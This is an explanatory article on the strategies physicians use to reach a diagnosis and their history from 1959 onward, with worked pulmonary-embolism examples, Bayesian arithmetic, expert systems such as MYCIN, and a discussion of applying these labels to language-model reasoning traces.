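# Physicians' diagnostic reasoning strategies and their use in describing the reasoning of language models

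## Five ways to reach a diagnosis

Diagnostic reasoning is the thinking a physician uses to identify a disease from a patient's complaints and findings. Psychologists, statisticians and medical teachers have studied it since the late 1950s, partly to teach it and partly because it often fails. Croskerry (2009) wrote in *A Universal Model of Diagnostic Reasoning* that 20% to 40% of autopsies contradict the physician's diagnosis, a rate that had barely changed in a century.

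Much of this research is an attempt to name the strategy a physician uses. Since 2023, researchers have applied the same names to language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. These models can write out reasoning as well as an answer. The written reasoning, called a reasoning trace, can read much like a physician thinking aloud, so it is tempting to label it the same way.

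In *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models*, Bazoge, Corvellec and colleagues (2026) used a list of five diagnostic strategies to sort 180 vignettes (short written patient cases for teaching or testing). The strategies are case recognition, hypothetico-deductive reasoning, forward chaining, algorithmic reasoning and probabilistic reasoning.

The differences are easiest to see in one invented patient. A 43-year-old woman comes to an emergency department a few hours after suddenly becoming short of breath. Her chest hurts when she breathes in, and she has coughed up a little blood. She may have a pulmonary embolism, a clot that has travelled through the veins (usually from a leg) and lodged in an artery of the lung. She may also have pneumonia, an infection of the lung tissue that can cause the same three symptoms. These two and less likely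 candidates, such as a lung tumour, make up her differential diagnosis, the list of diagnoses that could explain her findings. Missing a clot can kill her, but fewer than 10% of patients evaluated for pulmonary embolism have one, according to the current American guideline (Creager and colleagues, 2026).

### One patient, five routes

In **case recognition**, the physician reaches a diagnosis because the patient resembles earlier patients or a remembered typical picture of a disease. For example, a woman may remind the physician of an earlier patient who had a clot after a long flight. The physician thinks of a clot before weighing any evidence, and orders a scan. This strategy is also called pattern recognition or non-analytic reasoning. Its purest form is the spot diagnosis of a condition such as eczema or acne. In *Diagnostic strategies used in primary care*, physicians made spot diagnoses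 in about 20% of cases, and in 63% of those they used no further strategy.

Lung diseases are harder to recognize by resemblance than skin diseases. Pelaccia, writing for French emergency physicians, describes the typical pneumonia patient as older, with a fever and a productive cough, which would count against pneumonia here. But resemblance can mislead. *Pulmonary thromboembolism*, a 2024 case report, describes a 63-year-old woman whose chest pain and bloody sputum began on a long train journey. She then developed a fever, and physicians treated her for pneumonia. Her fever went away, but the pain and bloody sputum continued because she had a blood clot in her lung.

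A physician who uses **hypothetico-deductive reasoning** proposes a few candidate diagnoses early and then gathers findings to confirm or exclude them. Here the candidates are clot, pneumonia and perhaps tumour. To test for a clot, the physician asks whether the patient has had recent surgery, spent days in bed or taken oestrogen, and checks whether one calf is swollen. Fever, or a cough that has built up over a week, would favour pneumonia. Researchers also call this backward reasoning because it runs from disease to finding ("if this is a clot, I should find...").

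**Forward chaining** goes the other way, from findings to a diagnosis, by applying causal or conditional rules step by step. Pain on breathing in means that something is irritating the lining of the lung. Blood in the sputum means that lung tissue is bleeding. A patch of dying tissue at the lung's edge would cause both, and tissue dies when its blood supply stops. Since the symptoms began suddenly, something probably blocked an artery, usually a clot. The physician need not have thought of a clot until the last step. Each step is only as reliable as the rule it uses. Pneumonia also irritates the lining and causes bleeding, so the diagnosis here depends heavily on the sudden onset.

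In **algorithmic reasoning**, the physician follows a fixed series of yes-or-no branches that rules out diagnoses one by one. The YEARS algorithm is a well-studied chart for suspected clots, and Creager and colleagues consider it a reasonable way to decide who can skip a scan. The physician checks for three items: signs of a clot in the leg, coughing up blood, and pulmonary embolism being the most likely diagnosis. A blood test then measures D-dimer, a fragment that clots release as they break down. If no item is present, a D-dimer below 1,000 micrograms per litre rules out a clot without imaging. If at least one is present, the limit drops to 500. The woman has coughed up blood, so her limit is 500. With a D-dimer of 700 she gets a scan, but a patient with the same value and none of the three items does not.

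The physician can follow the chart without knowing why its limits are set where they are, and it works well. In *YEARS clinical decision rule for diagnosing pulmonary embolism*, van Maanen, la Roi-Teeuw and colleagues (2025) followed 748 patients of Dutch family doctors. The chart ruled out a clot in 603 of them, three of whom turned out to have one.

**Probabilistic reasoning** starts from how common a disease is and revises that probability with each finding. Fewer than one in ten people in the woman's position have a clot, so a clot starts as the less likely explanation. How much each finding changes the estimate depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often it occurs in people with the disease than in people without it. Blood in the sputum, for example, is alarming, and YEARS halves the limit when a patient has it. Yet only about one in twenty of the 360 patients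 with clots in *Clinical Presentation of Acute Pulmonary Embolism* had it, and van Maanen and colleagues found it at about the same rate in their patients, nearly all of whom had no clot. The two groups came from different settings, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the symptom should change the estimate less than a physician would intuitively expect.

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising the probability of a diagnosis. The result is a degree of belief, and the physician still has to decide how to act on it. Creager and colleagues set one threshold at 50%. The patient goes straight to imaging if the probability is higher and has a D-dimer test first if it is lower.

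### Why one visit can earn several labels

The five strategies look like five boxes, but they differ from one another in several respects at once.

| Strategy | Direction | Awareness | Draws on | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case recognition | Whole picture to disease | Mostly automatic | Remembered patients | A diagnosis |
| Hypothetico-deductive | Disease to findings | Deliberate testing, though candidates often come to mind unbidden | Knowledge of what each disease produces | Candidates kept or dropped |
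| Forward chaining | Findings to disease | Deliberate | Causal or conditional rules | A diagnosis |
| Algorithmic | Findings to disease, by exclusion | Deliberate | A chart, usually somebody else's | Ruled out or not |
| Probabilistic | Either | Deliberate | Frequencies | A probability |

Case recognition differs from the other strategies mainly in being automatic and relying on memory. Forward chaining and hypothetico-deductive reasoning differ in direction. Probabilistic reasoning differs from the rest because it gives its answer in degrees of likelihood. A physician can combine these strategies, for example by reasoning backward with degrees of likelihood, or by recognising a disease and then testing that diagnosis.

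Physicians routinely combine case recognition with hypothetico-deductive reasoning. Nendaz, Charlin and colleagues (2005) give an example from dermatology in *Le raisonnement clinique*, a French-language review for medical teachers. A spot on the skin looks like a basal cell cancer, which should have a pearly edge and fine visible vessels, so the physician looks for those. Identifying the likely cancer is case recognition, and checking for the expected features is hypothetico-deductive reasoning. *Which Clinical Reasoning Models Are Used by Physiotherapists, Occupational Therapists*, a review covering these and related professions, found pattern recognition in 19 studies, in 16 of them alongside hypothetico-deductive reasoning. Bazoge and colleagues include the overlap in their definition of hypothetico-deductive reasoning, in which the hypotheses often come from intuitive pattern recognition.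 They gave each vignette a single "predominant" type for analysis but acknowledged that physicians often mix approaches.

Even the flow chart for lung clots relies partly on recognition. One of the three YEARS items is the physician's own opinion that a clot is the most likely diagnosis, and the chart doesn't specify how to form that opinion. The Dutch study recruited patients by two routes, and family doctors ticked this item for 26% of patients in one group and 10% in the other, although the shares who had a clot were much closer (7.5% and 5.1%). The Wells score, an older points system for the same decision, gives the physician's opinion three points, as many as a swollen, painful leg. The French family doctors in *I Can't Find Anything Wrong* did not use the Wells score, but the study suggested that a doctor could enter a feeling of alarm into the score through those three points.

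### Other ways of cutting it up

Other researchers have proposed lists that overlap with this one but put the boundaries elsewhere, which suggests that the five categories are not natural kinds.

The American physician Jerome Kassirer distinguished probabilistic, causal and deterministic reasoning. Takeuchi, Okuhara and Hatakeyama (2025), in *Quantitative Analysis of Diagnostic Reasoning Using Initial Electronic Medical Records*, describe what each is for. Probabilistic reasoning produces hypotheses from statistical associations between findings and diseases. Causal reasoning checks whether a hypothesis is coherent but cannot produce one. Deterministic reasoning is the routine procedure for a familiar problem. Two of these terms resemble entries in the five-way list but have different roles there. Causal rules in forward chaining lead the physician to the diagnosis, which causal reasoning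 cannot do in Kassirer's scheme. If a physician thinks of a clot and then works out that it would explain both the pain and the blood, Kassirer would call this causal reasoning, but on the five-way list it is probably hypothesis testing.

A group at the University of Calgary distinguishes three strategies: pattern recognition, hypothetico-deductive reasoning and scheme-inductive reasoning. In scheme-inductive reasoning, the physician works through a learned tree of causes for a presenting problem and chooses a branch at each step. For the breathless woman, the tree might first divide into heart and lung, and then lung into airways, tissue and blood vessels. Coderre, Harasym and colleagues (2004), in *The impact of two multiple-choice question formats on the problem-solving strategies*, describe the direction as forward, with a "crucial test" at each fork that eliminates some causes. Scheme-inductive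 reasoning therefore overlaps with three of the five strategies. It resembles forward chaining in its direction and algorithmic reasoning in its branches. It is also partly probabilistic, because a finding at a fork is seldom conclusive. Moosapour, Raza and colleagues (2011), in *Conceptualization of category-oriented likelihood ratio*, point out that such a finding makes one whole category of disease more likely and another less.

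Croskerry reduces the five strategies to two, using dual-process theory from psychology. System 1 thinking is fast, automatic and associative, while System 2 thinking is slow, effortful and rule-based. In his model, a presentation the physician recognises triggers System 1, and an unrecognised one calls for System 2. Case recognition is the only one of the five strategies that falls under System 1. Hypothesis testing, Bayesian calculation and branching algorithms all belong to System 2, though he calls using an algorithm analytic decision making "by proxy" because experts worked out the branches beforehand.

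The two systems interact often, though. With practice, System 2 work becomes System 1 recognition. A student puzzles over a first shingles rash but later recognizes one at sight. System 2 can overrule System 1, as when a rash that looks like shingles turns out to cross the midline of the body. System 1 can also overrule System 2. Croskerry gives the example of a physician who knows a decision rule for pulmonary embolism and thinks it is the best approach, but follows a feeling about the patient instead. He also cautions that some medical reasoning doesn't fit neatly into either system.

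Bazoge and colleagues, who work in Nantes, cite no source for their five-way list, so its origin has to be inferred from its wording. Part of it seems to come from clinical epidemiology. In *Le difficile enseignement de la démarche clinique* (2008), Pestiaux and Vanwelde, two Belgian teachers of general practice, credit the epidemiologist David Sackett with four strategies: pattern recognition, the algorithm, exhaustive data collection and the hypothetico-deductive method. They describe the algorithm as a binary path that proceeds by steps and successive eliminations, which is very close to the Nantes definition. The rest seems to come from a review by Nendaz and colleagues, who treat hypothetico-deductive reasoning as backward chaining, describe forward chaining as the application of "causal or conditional" rules (a phrase that also appears in the 2026 paper), and add a Bayesian approach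 and non-analytic recognition. Combining the two sets and leaving out exhaustive data collection gives the five-way list.

Nendaz and colleagues included the Bayesian approach but warned that it is a *prescriptive* method for improving diagnosis and that clinicians do not naturally reason this way. The 2026 list omits this distinction and includes Bayesian reasoning as one of five types. *Transforming clinical reasoning*, a paper from January 2026, instead keeps the three Calgary strategies and describes Bayesian reasoning as part of all of them, to different degrees.

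### What the label is attached to

Researchers usually identify physicians' reasoning strategies by coding a think-aloud protocol, a record of what a person says while solving a problem. In a variant of this method, Coderre and colleagues asked twenty gastroenterologists and twenty final-year medical students to answer eight written questions, and only afterwards to explain to two judges how they had reached each diagnosis. The judges scored pattern recognition if a person went directly to one diagnosis and barely considered alternatives, and hypothetico-deductive reasoning if the person went through the alternatives one by one. They scored scheme-inductive reasoning if the explanation included particular divisions, such as small bowel versus large bowel in a case of diarrhoea. Agreement between the judges' initial scores was 0.84, and they differed mostly over people who had used more than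 one strategy.

That 0.84 is a correlation, which shows whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. Many later studies report kappa instead, the agreement between two raters after subtracting what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in his or her usual proportions. Suppose two physicians label 100 accounts as either case recognition or hypothetico-deductive, each chooses case recognition 70 times, and they agree on 80 accounts. Then $p_o$ is 0.80 and $p_e$ is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

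Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one label dominates. If both physicians choose case recognition for 95 of 100 accounts and never choose the other label for the same account, they agree on 90 accounts. Chance alone would give 90.5, so kappa is slightly below zero. A low kappa can therefore mean that the raters see things differently, or only that the accounts varied little.

Even perfect agreement on a label doesn't settle what it describes. It could describe the *case*, meaning that a certain strategy suits the problem. Bazoge and colleagues used their five types this way. Physicians wrote a reference path to each diagnosis and labelled the vignette before any model had answered it. A label could also describe the *account*, meaning what the reasoner said or wrote, which is what the Calgary judges had in front of them. Or it could describe the *process* that produced the answer.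 Physicians' accounts are an uncertain guide to this process because, as Takeuchi and colleagues note, diagnostic reasoning becomes automatic with experience and physicians grow less aware of it.

A case, the written account of it and the physician's reasoning process can each fit a different strategy, as the example of the breathless woman shows. Her physician recognises a clot within seconds. The notes, written up an hour later, list clot and pneumonia as candidates and record the findings for and against each. A colleague then turns the notes into a test vignette and files it under algorithmic reasoning because the YEARS chart leads to the right decision. The case is algorithmic, the account is hypothetico-deductive and the process was case recognition, although nobody has made a mistake. If a language model now takes the test, its reasoning trace is one more account. A reader cannot tell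 from the label on the vignette or the wording of the trace whether the trace is faithful, meaning that it reflects the process that produced the answer.

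## Diagnosis as calculation and as flow chart, from 1959

The attempt to turn diagnosis into calculation began with Robert Ledley, a dentist who had moved into computing, and Lee Lusted, a radiologist. In *Reasoning foundations of medical diagnosis* (1959), they proposed that physicians could work out a diagnosis with symbolic logic, probability and a theory of how to value outcomes. Fieschi and Gouvernet pointed out forty years later, in *Reasoning Foundations of Medical Diagnosis Revisited*, that few clinicians in 1959 knew any of the three.

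The physician first uses logic to list the possible diagnoses. He or she writes down what medicine knows about the diseases (E) and the patient's findings (G), then looks for the diagnosis f that makes the formula E → (G → f) true, meaning that, given this knowledge, these findings imply this diagnosis. Suppose that pneumonia always shows on a chest X-ray, and that anyone with the breathless woman's symptoms must have a clot, pneumonia or both. A clear X-ray then rules out pneumonia, with or without a clot, so the diagnosis must be a clot alone. Medicine has few rules this strict, so several diagnoses usually remain possible. The physician then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each, and chooses the action with the best expected outcome, weighing how good or bad each result would be by how likely it is.

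This method requires a lot of a physician. The list of diseases has to be complete, because Ledley and Lusted thought most errors came from diagnoses nobody had considered. The physician also needs to know how often each disease produces each finding and how common each disease is among their own patients. Textbooks can supply the first figure but not the second, which varies with place and season and needs constant updating. The physician also has to assign a value to every outcome, including death.

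Fieschi and Gouvernet list several limits of the scheme. It treats each finding as either present or absent, and it works easily only if the patient has one disease. They consider its most important limit to be that it takes in all the findings at once. It gives the physician no way to choose the next question, although choosing questions is much of what a physician does with a new patient.

### Revising a probability

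Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

$$\text{odds after the finding} = \text{odds before the finding} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

Take the breathless woman again, with illustrative numbers. Her physician puts the chance of a clot at 15%, so the odds are 0.15 / 0.85, or about 0.18. She has a blood test with a sensitivity of 95%, meaning that 95 of 100 people with a clot test positive. Its specificity is 40%, meaning that 40 of 100 people without a clot test negative. The likelihood ratio of a negative result compares how often the two groups get one:

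$$LR^- = \frac{1 - \text{sensitivity}}{\text{specificity}} = \frac{0.05}{0.40} = 0.125$$

If her test is negative, the odds of a clot fall to 0.18 × 0.125, or about 0.022, which is a probability of about 2%, so the test is good for ruling out a clot. It is nearly useless for confirming one, because a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.6, and raises the probability only from 15% to 22%.

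The same negative result is less reassuring in a patient who was more likely to have a clot in the lung before the test. If the probability starts at 50%, the odds are 1. A negative test reduces the odds to 0.125, which is still a probability of about 11%. Few physicians would send home a patient with a one-in-nine chance of a clot, and this is the reasoning behind the American guideline's 50% threshold.

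### When findings come in pairs

A physician usually has a dozen findings to combine. The obvious method, multiplying their likelihood ratios, is correct only if the findings are independent both among people who have the disease and among people who don't. Among people with a clot, for example, those who cough up blood must be no more likely than the others to have pain on breathing in. This is probably not the case, because one patch of dying tissue at the edge of the lung can cause both the pain and the blood.

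Without the assumption, though, the calculation needs a separate figure for every combination of findings. Fifty yes-or-no findings have more than a quadrillion combinations.

In 1961, Warner, Toronto and colleagues were among the first to try the method on patients, in *A Mathematical Approach to Medical Diagnosis*. They chose congenital heart disease because catheter studies and surgery could later reveal the true diagnosis. Their table had 33 rows, 32 for diseases and one for a normal heart, and 50 columns of findings. Its 1,650 probabilities came from published data, the records of 1,035 patients and, for rare defects, the researchers' own estimates.

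Warner and colleagues tried to keep related findings out of the table. Clubbing, a swelling of the fingertips, occurs in the same heart patients as severe cyanosis, a blue colour of the skin. Counting the two separately would make any disease that causes them look too likely when both are present and too unlikely when both are absent, so the team treated them as a single finding.

In an example from Moosapour and colleagues, a young woman starts with a 12% probability of a urinary infection. Painful urination, frequent urination, the absence of vaginal discharge and her own belief that she has another infection have likelihood ratios of 1.5, 1.8, 3.1 and 4, which together raise the probability to 81%. She also has no vaginal irritation, which has a likelihood ratio of 2.7. Multiplying that in as well would overstate the probability, at 92%, because irritation and discharge tend to occur together.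 They therefore advise using only the more informative of the two.

Their own calculation may break this rule. The woman presumably thinks she has an infection because urinating is painful and frequent, so the 4 probably already includes much of the 1.5 and the 1.8. Leaving those two out gives a little over 60%. Both calculations are arithmetically correct, so the answer depends on a judgement about which findings are really the same evidence.

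Later programs tried to build that judgement in. *A diagnostic method that uses causal knowledge and linear programming* describes a network that links findings by cause, so the calculation can account for one finding making another more likely. When the exact probabilities are unknown, the method computes upper and lower bounds.

In Warner and colleagues' first 36 cases, the simple version's most probable diagnosis was right at least as often as that of three experienced cardiologists working from the same information. In one case, the calculation favoured tetralogy of Fallot, a combination of four heart defects, when it used only the findings the patient had. When it also used the findings he lacked, the probability of tetralogy fell to 11%, and that of isolated narrowing of the pulmonary valve or the channel below it rose to 83%. Surgery confirmed a narrowed valve. The probability of isolated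 narrowing would have been 97% if the patient had not also complained of breathlessness when lying flat. Warner and colleagues suspected that such complaints hindered the program as often as they helped, because it is hard to establish whether a patient really has these symptoms.

They also argued that a wrong prediction could only discredit their table of numbers, because the equation followed from the definition of probability. Bayes' rule does follow from that definition, but their equation also multiplied the probabilities of the findings together, which assumes that the findings are independent, and in real patients they may not be. Warner, Toronto and Veasy (1964), in *Experience with Baye's Theorem for Computer Analysis of Congenital Heart Disease*, nevertheless reported accuracy equal to an experienced specialist's.

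### Charts for people who are not physicians

A clinician can follow a flow chart without doing arithmetic at the bedside. In the early 1970s, Beth Israel Hospital in Boston and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory wrote protocols that let nurses and physician assistants handle common complaints such as headache. The nurse asked a fixed set of questions, and certain answers meant the patient had to see a physician.

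A chart of this kind replaces probabilities with cut-offs. In the example above, a physician might decide to scan anyone whose chance of a clot after the blood test is over 3%. A chart could approximate this with one question (is a clot the most likely diagnosis?) and send everyone who gets a "yes" to the scanner. Patients with a 5% and a 20% chance before the test go down the same branch, although a negative test leaves the first at 0.7% and the second at 3%. The chart's designers have also decided in advance how many missed clots are worth one avoided scan. Ledley and Lusted wanted each physician to make that judgement openly, but the chart's user may not notice that anyone has made it.

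In return, a chart can avoid the independence problem, because its developers don't have to multiply anything. They can follow the patients who reach the end of a branch and count how many turn out to have the disease, as the Dutch researchers did with YEARS. The count already reflects any relationships among the findings. But each branch needs enough patients to count, so a tested chart can have only a few branches.

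Some patients don't fit any of the flow charts. For example, a woman might become breathless after a week on a blood thinner. The drug lowers D-dimer, so a low value is less reassuring, and the original YEARS study excluded patients like her. Nothing on the chart would stop a hurried physician from using it for her anyway. A nurse following a protocol could fetch a physician when a patient didn't fit it, but the physician has to reason in some other way.

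Charts are most useful to people with little experience of a problem. *Differential Diagnosis*, a 2019 lecture at MIT, reports that MIT had stopped using its charts but that junior doctors still keep similar manuals for tropical diseases, because someone who trained in Boston has seen too few cases to become an expert. *Artificial Intelligence in Digital Self-Diagnosis Tools* reports that many programs that advise clinicians also use branching logic, which people coded by hand from guidelines and other medical knowledge.

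### Programs made of rules

By the early 1970s some researchers were dissatisfied with both the older flow charts and the probability programs. Szolovits and Pauker recall in *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited* that Anthony Gorry, who had worked on probabilistic diagnosis himself, rejected both. The alternative was the expert system, a program that applies a large store of specialist knowledge to a problem.

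The best-known medical example is MYCIN, which a Stanford group developed in the 1970s to advise physicians on bacterial infections and antibiotics. Its knowledge consisted mostly of rules of the form "if there is evidence that A and B are true, conclude that there is evidence for C". A separate part of the program decided which rules to apply and when. This made it easy to change a rule without rewriting the program, and infectious disease specialists could read and criticise the rules.

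The terms forward chaining and backward chaining describe the order in which such a program applies its rules. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, by MYCIN's makers, gives an example with two rules, "if A, then B" and "if B, then C". A program that chains forward starts with the known fact A, concludes B, and from B concludes C. A program that chains backward starts with the goal of finding out about C. It looks for a rule that ends in C, sees that it needs B, looks for a rule that ends in B, and asks the user whether A is true. Both programs use the same rules and reach the same conclusion, so a reader who sees only the finished argument from A to C can't tell which program produced it.

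*The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* gives practical reasons why MYCIN mainly chained backward. Forward chaining would have required the physician to type in all the relevant findings at the start, in words the program could process. Working back from a goal, MYCIN could ask for one fact at a time and accept one-word answers. Physicians complained that the questions came in an unfamiliar order, so MYCIN's developers added some standard opening questions and rules that worked forward from the answers.

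Medical researchers also call hypothetico-deductive reasoning "backward", but MYCIN did not reason that way. It went through every rule that bore on its goal, because its makers had no good way to narrow the possible bacteria and so thought it unrealistic to begin by proposing likely ones. An earlier Stanford program, DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of chemical compounds, reasoned more like a hypothesis-testing physician. It proposed hypotheses and tested them, but it used its rules in the forward direction to do so. Readers moving between computing and medicine therefore have to check whether "forward" and "backward" refer to the use of rules or to the early proposal of diagnoses.

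MYCIN's rules are also weaker evidence about how physicians think than they may seem. Asking the specialists to tell everything they knew was useless. The group made progress by discussing difficult patients and pressing the specialists to justify each question and decision. The resulting rules record how the specialists defended their decisions, which they may have reached in another way.

Few of the rules were certain, so each carried a number for the strength of its conclusion, its certainty factor. When two rules supported the same conclusion with strengths a and b, MYCIN combined them like this:

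$$c = a + b(1 - a)$$

With strengths of 0.6 and 0.5 the result is 0.8, because the second rule closes half of the gap between 0.6 and 1. MYCIN's developers, who had arrived at the scheme by intuition, presented it as an alternative to probability theory. The physicist Barclay Adams showed in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* (1976) that much of it was equivalent to ordinary probability theory with independence assumed. The rules therefore had the same problem that Warner and colleagues faced with clubbing and cyanosis, since two rules that depended on the same underlying fact would both add to the total.

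### What physicians say when asked for a number

None of these programs tested whether physicians reason with probabilities. The usual test is to give physicians the relevant numbers and ask them for the resulting probability. In 1978, Ward Casscells and two colleagues asked 60 people at Harvard Medical School (20 students, 20 junior doctors and 20 senior physicians) how likely it is that someone who tests positive for a disease has it, if nothing else is known about the person. The disease affects one person in 1,000, and the test has a false positive rate of 5%.

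Among 1,000 people, the one who is ill and about 50 who are healthy test positive, so the correct answer is about 2%. Eleven of the 60 gave that answer. The most common answer was 95%, which 27 gave, and the average was 56%.

In 1982 David Eddy, a physician who studied medical decisions, described a similar error with a question about a woman whose chance of breast cancer was 1% before her mammogram. The test detected 79% of cancers and gave a false positive in 9.6% of healthy women. After a positive result, her chance of cancer was just under 8%, but about 95 of 100 physicians put it near 75%. Eddy thought they had confused the chance that a woman with cancer tests positive with the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer. His sample was informal, so the figure of 95 is less reliable than Casscells's figures.

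The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer replied that much of the error comes from how the question is worded. People learn from experience by meeting cases one at a time, and they remember something closer to a count than a percentage. He therefore rewrote such problems in natural frequencies, which are counts of people from a single starting group. For example, of 1,000 women, 10 have breast cancer, and 8 of these have a positive mammogram. Of the 990 without cancer, about 95 also have a positive mammogram. With the problem in this form, it is easier to see that 8 of the roughly 103 women with a positive mammogram have cancer.

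In 1998, Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave 48 German physicians four diagnostic problems, two in percentages and two in natural frequencies. The physicians reasoned correctly in 10% of cases with percentages and in 46% with frequencies. Such a large improvement from a change of wording makes it hard to argue that physicians can't do this kind of reasoning, although more than half of their answers were still wrong with frequencies.

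The breathless woman's test can be put in the same form. Of 2,000 patients like her, 300 have a clot, and 15 of them test negative. The other 1,700 have no clot, and 680 of them test negative. So 15 of the 695 negative results, or about 2%, are wrong.

All three studies supplied the starting probability, which physicians must estimate for real patients. In a survey published in 2021, Daniel Morgan and colleagues had respondents estimate it themselves. They described four outpatient situations to 553 American practitioners, mostly residents and senior physicians with some nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and asked for the probability of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. They compared the median answers with ranges from published research.

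| Disease and test | After a positive result | Research | After a negative result | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 95% | 46–65% | 50% | 10–19% |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 50% | 3–9% | 5% | under 0.05% |
| Reduced blood flow to the heart, stress test | 70% | 2–11% | 5% | 0.4–2.5% |
| Urinary infection, urine culture | 80% | 0–8.3% | 5% | 0–0.1% |

Every estimate is too high, and in some rows the main fault is the starting estimate rather than the revision. The practitioners put the pneumonia patient's initial probability at 80%, when research suggested 25% to 42%. After a negative X-ray, they lowered this to 50%, about as large a change in the odds as the evidence supports. With the stress test, they started too high and also updated badly, treating a positive result as roughly eight times stronger evidence than it is. Natural frequencies would help with the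 updating but can't supply a starting figure that the physician doesn't know.

One weakness of written scenarios is that a practitioner who writes "80%" may only mean "I would treat this". Even so, it is hard to describe the practitioners who gave these answers as calculating probabilities.

### Learning the numbers, or learning why

Physicians who lack the probabilities could be taught them. *Research in clinical reasoning* (Norman, 2005) describes an experiment in which Elieson and Papa taught one group of learners how probable each symptom was in several diseases, and taught another group the same symptoms with words such as "usually". The first group scored about 70% on diagnosis and the second about 58%. Percentages allow a learner to rank two diseases that both "usually" cause a cough.

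But numbers are hard to remember. Nicole Woods, with Norman and another colleague, used the same materials and again taught one group the probabilities, but taught the other group the mechanism behind each symptom. The two groups did equally well when tested immediately, but a week later the mechanism group was ahead by about 10%. Norman suggests that a mechanism gives some coherence to what is otherwise a list. Someone who has forgotten how often a lung clot causes pain can still work out from the mechanism that it might cause pain.

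These results come from learners who had just been taught the material. They show that probabilities can guide a diagnosis, but not that they normally do. Some researchers hold that experts remember something like Warner's table and combine its entries much as Bayes' rule would. Norman objects that experts know more than novices about nearly everything in their field, including mechanisms, rare diseases and individual patients, so showing that they also know more probabilities doesn't show that they use them to diagnose.

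### A description or a standard

The pioneers thought they were describing how physicians reason. In their subtitle, Ledley and Lusted promised to "aid our understanding of how physicians reason", and Warner and colleagues said their equation expressed the logical process a clinician uses. But in 2005 Norman left decision analysis out of his review of clinical reasoning, on the grounds that it deals mainly with what doctors should do. Eva (2004), in *What every teacher needs to know about clinical reasoning*, notes that the Bayesian model assumes physicians know how common each diagnosis is and how strongly each finding bears on it, but Morgan's practitioners often knew neither.

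Probabilistic reasoning describes physicians only loosely. They usually move their estimates in the right direction after a test, and they do better when the numbers are given as counts, but few of them do anything like the calculation. Probabilistic reasoning is much easier to defend as a standard for diagnosis. In 1972 the British surgeon Tim de Dombal and his colleagues compared a Bayesian program with hospital doctors on 304 patients with acute abdominal pain. The program was right in 91.8% of cases, and the most senior doctor to see each patient was right in 79.6%.

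A physician can meet that standard without calculating anything. One who follows YEARS makes decisions that agree with the probabilities because other people have already counted the patients. An experienced physician may do as well by remembering similar cases. A physician who writes "clot unlikely, about 2%" may have calculated the figure, read it off a chart or estimated it by intuition.

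## Reasoning from hypotheses or from findings, 1970s to 2002

In the early 1970s, research groups at Michigan State University and at McMaster University in Canada began watching physicians diagnose. They hoped to find a reasoning process that experts use and medical schools could teach. Arthur Elstein and Lee Shulman led the work at Michigan State and, with Sarah Sprafka, published it in 1978 as *Medical Problem Solving*. The neurologist Howard Barrows and his colleague Victor Neufeld did similar work at McMaster.

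Both groups expected the process to be much the same whatever the disease. *Problem solving skills versus knowledge acquisition* (Servant-Miklos, 2018) traces this expectation to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who compared the mind to a computer and thought people solve problems by general methods that don't depend on the subject. Newell and Simon looked for these methods by asking people to talk while solving a problem, and Elstein and Shulman borrowed the technique.

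### Watching physicians with simulated patients

Experienced physicians and students at several stages of training interviewed and examined simulated patients, people trained to act out a disease. Participants at Michigan State thought aloud as they worked, while those at McMaster watched a video of the encounter afterward and told the researchers what they had been thinking. The McMaster participants already knew how the encounter had ended, so their accounts may make their early thoughts look more purposeful than they were.

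Both groups concluded that physicians use hypothetico-deductive reasoning. The physician proposes candidate diagnoses from very little information, perhaps only the breathless woman's age, the sudden onset and how ill she looks. The physician then uses each later finding as evidence for or against each candidate, and keeps, drops or replaces candidates until one is likely enough to act on.

The evidence often supports competing diagnoses. Eva opens his essay with a similar patient who had also vomited and had a sore throat. According to the textbook he cites, those two features suggest pneumonia, while coughing up blood suggests a clot. A physician testing both hypotheses would have to keep both for the moment and look for a finding that distinguishes them.

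Physicians form their first diagnostic hypotheses early in an encounter. Norman, who was a research assistant at McMaster, describes several within the first few minutes. Schmidt and Mamede (2020), in *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*, put the number at "one or a few". The list is probably short because people can keep only a few things in mind at once.

Early hypotheses give physicians a way to choose the next question, a problem that Ledley and Lusted had left open. Without a hypothesis, a physician has to ask about everything. *Clinical problem solving and diagnostic decision making* (Elstein and Schwarz, 2002) describes diagnosis on this model as a guided search for the findings that each hypothesis predicts.

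The drawback is that the search depends heavily on the first few ideas. In 1982 Barrows, Norman, Neufeld and a colleague published a study of randomly chosen general practitioners. The physicians almost always settled on the right diagnosis if it was among their first ideas, but missed it about six times out of seven if it wasn't. Elstein and Schwarz add that physicians can quickly become committed to a hypothesis, which makes it harder to rethink the problem as new findings come in.

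The groups at the two universities were not independent, so their reaching the same model is weaker support for it than it may seem. Neufeld had studied medical education at Michigan State, and Norman told Servant-Miklos that he and Barrows had a close relationship with Elstein's team.

### Students do it too

The researchers found that people at every level tested hypotheses about as much and in about the same way, which suggests that hypothesis testing isn't what makes someone an expert. According to Norman, experts came up with better hypotheses than students did, but not more of them, and not more quickly. Gathering more information about a patient was also a poor sign of expertise.

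Elstein and Schwarz describe a somewhat larger difference, in which experienced physicians rapidly form hypotheses and a plan, while some novices have trouble moving beyond collecting data. They agree with Norman about the quality of the hypotheses, though, and concede that successful and unsuccessful diagnosticians both use the method.

A student who sees the breathless woman might think of asthma and a panic attack and ask sensible questions about each. The student is testing hypotheses as properly as a senior physician who thinks of a clot and pneumonia, but will probably miss the clot. The label "hypothetico-deductive" fits both of them, so an observer can't use it to tell which one to trust.

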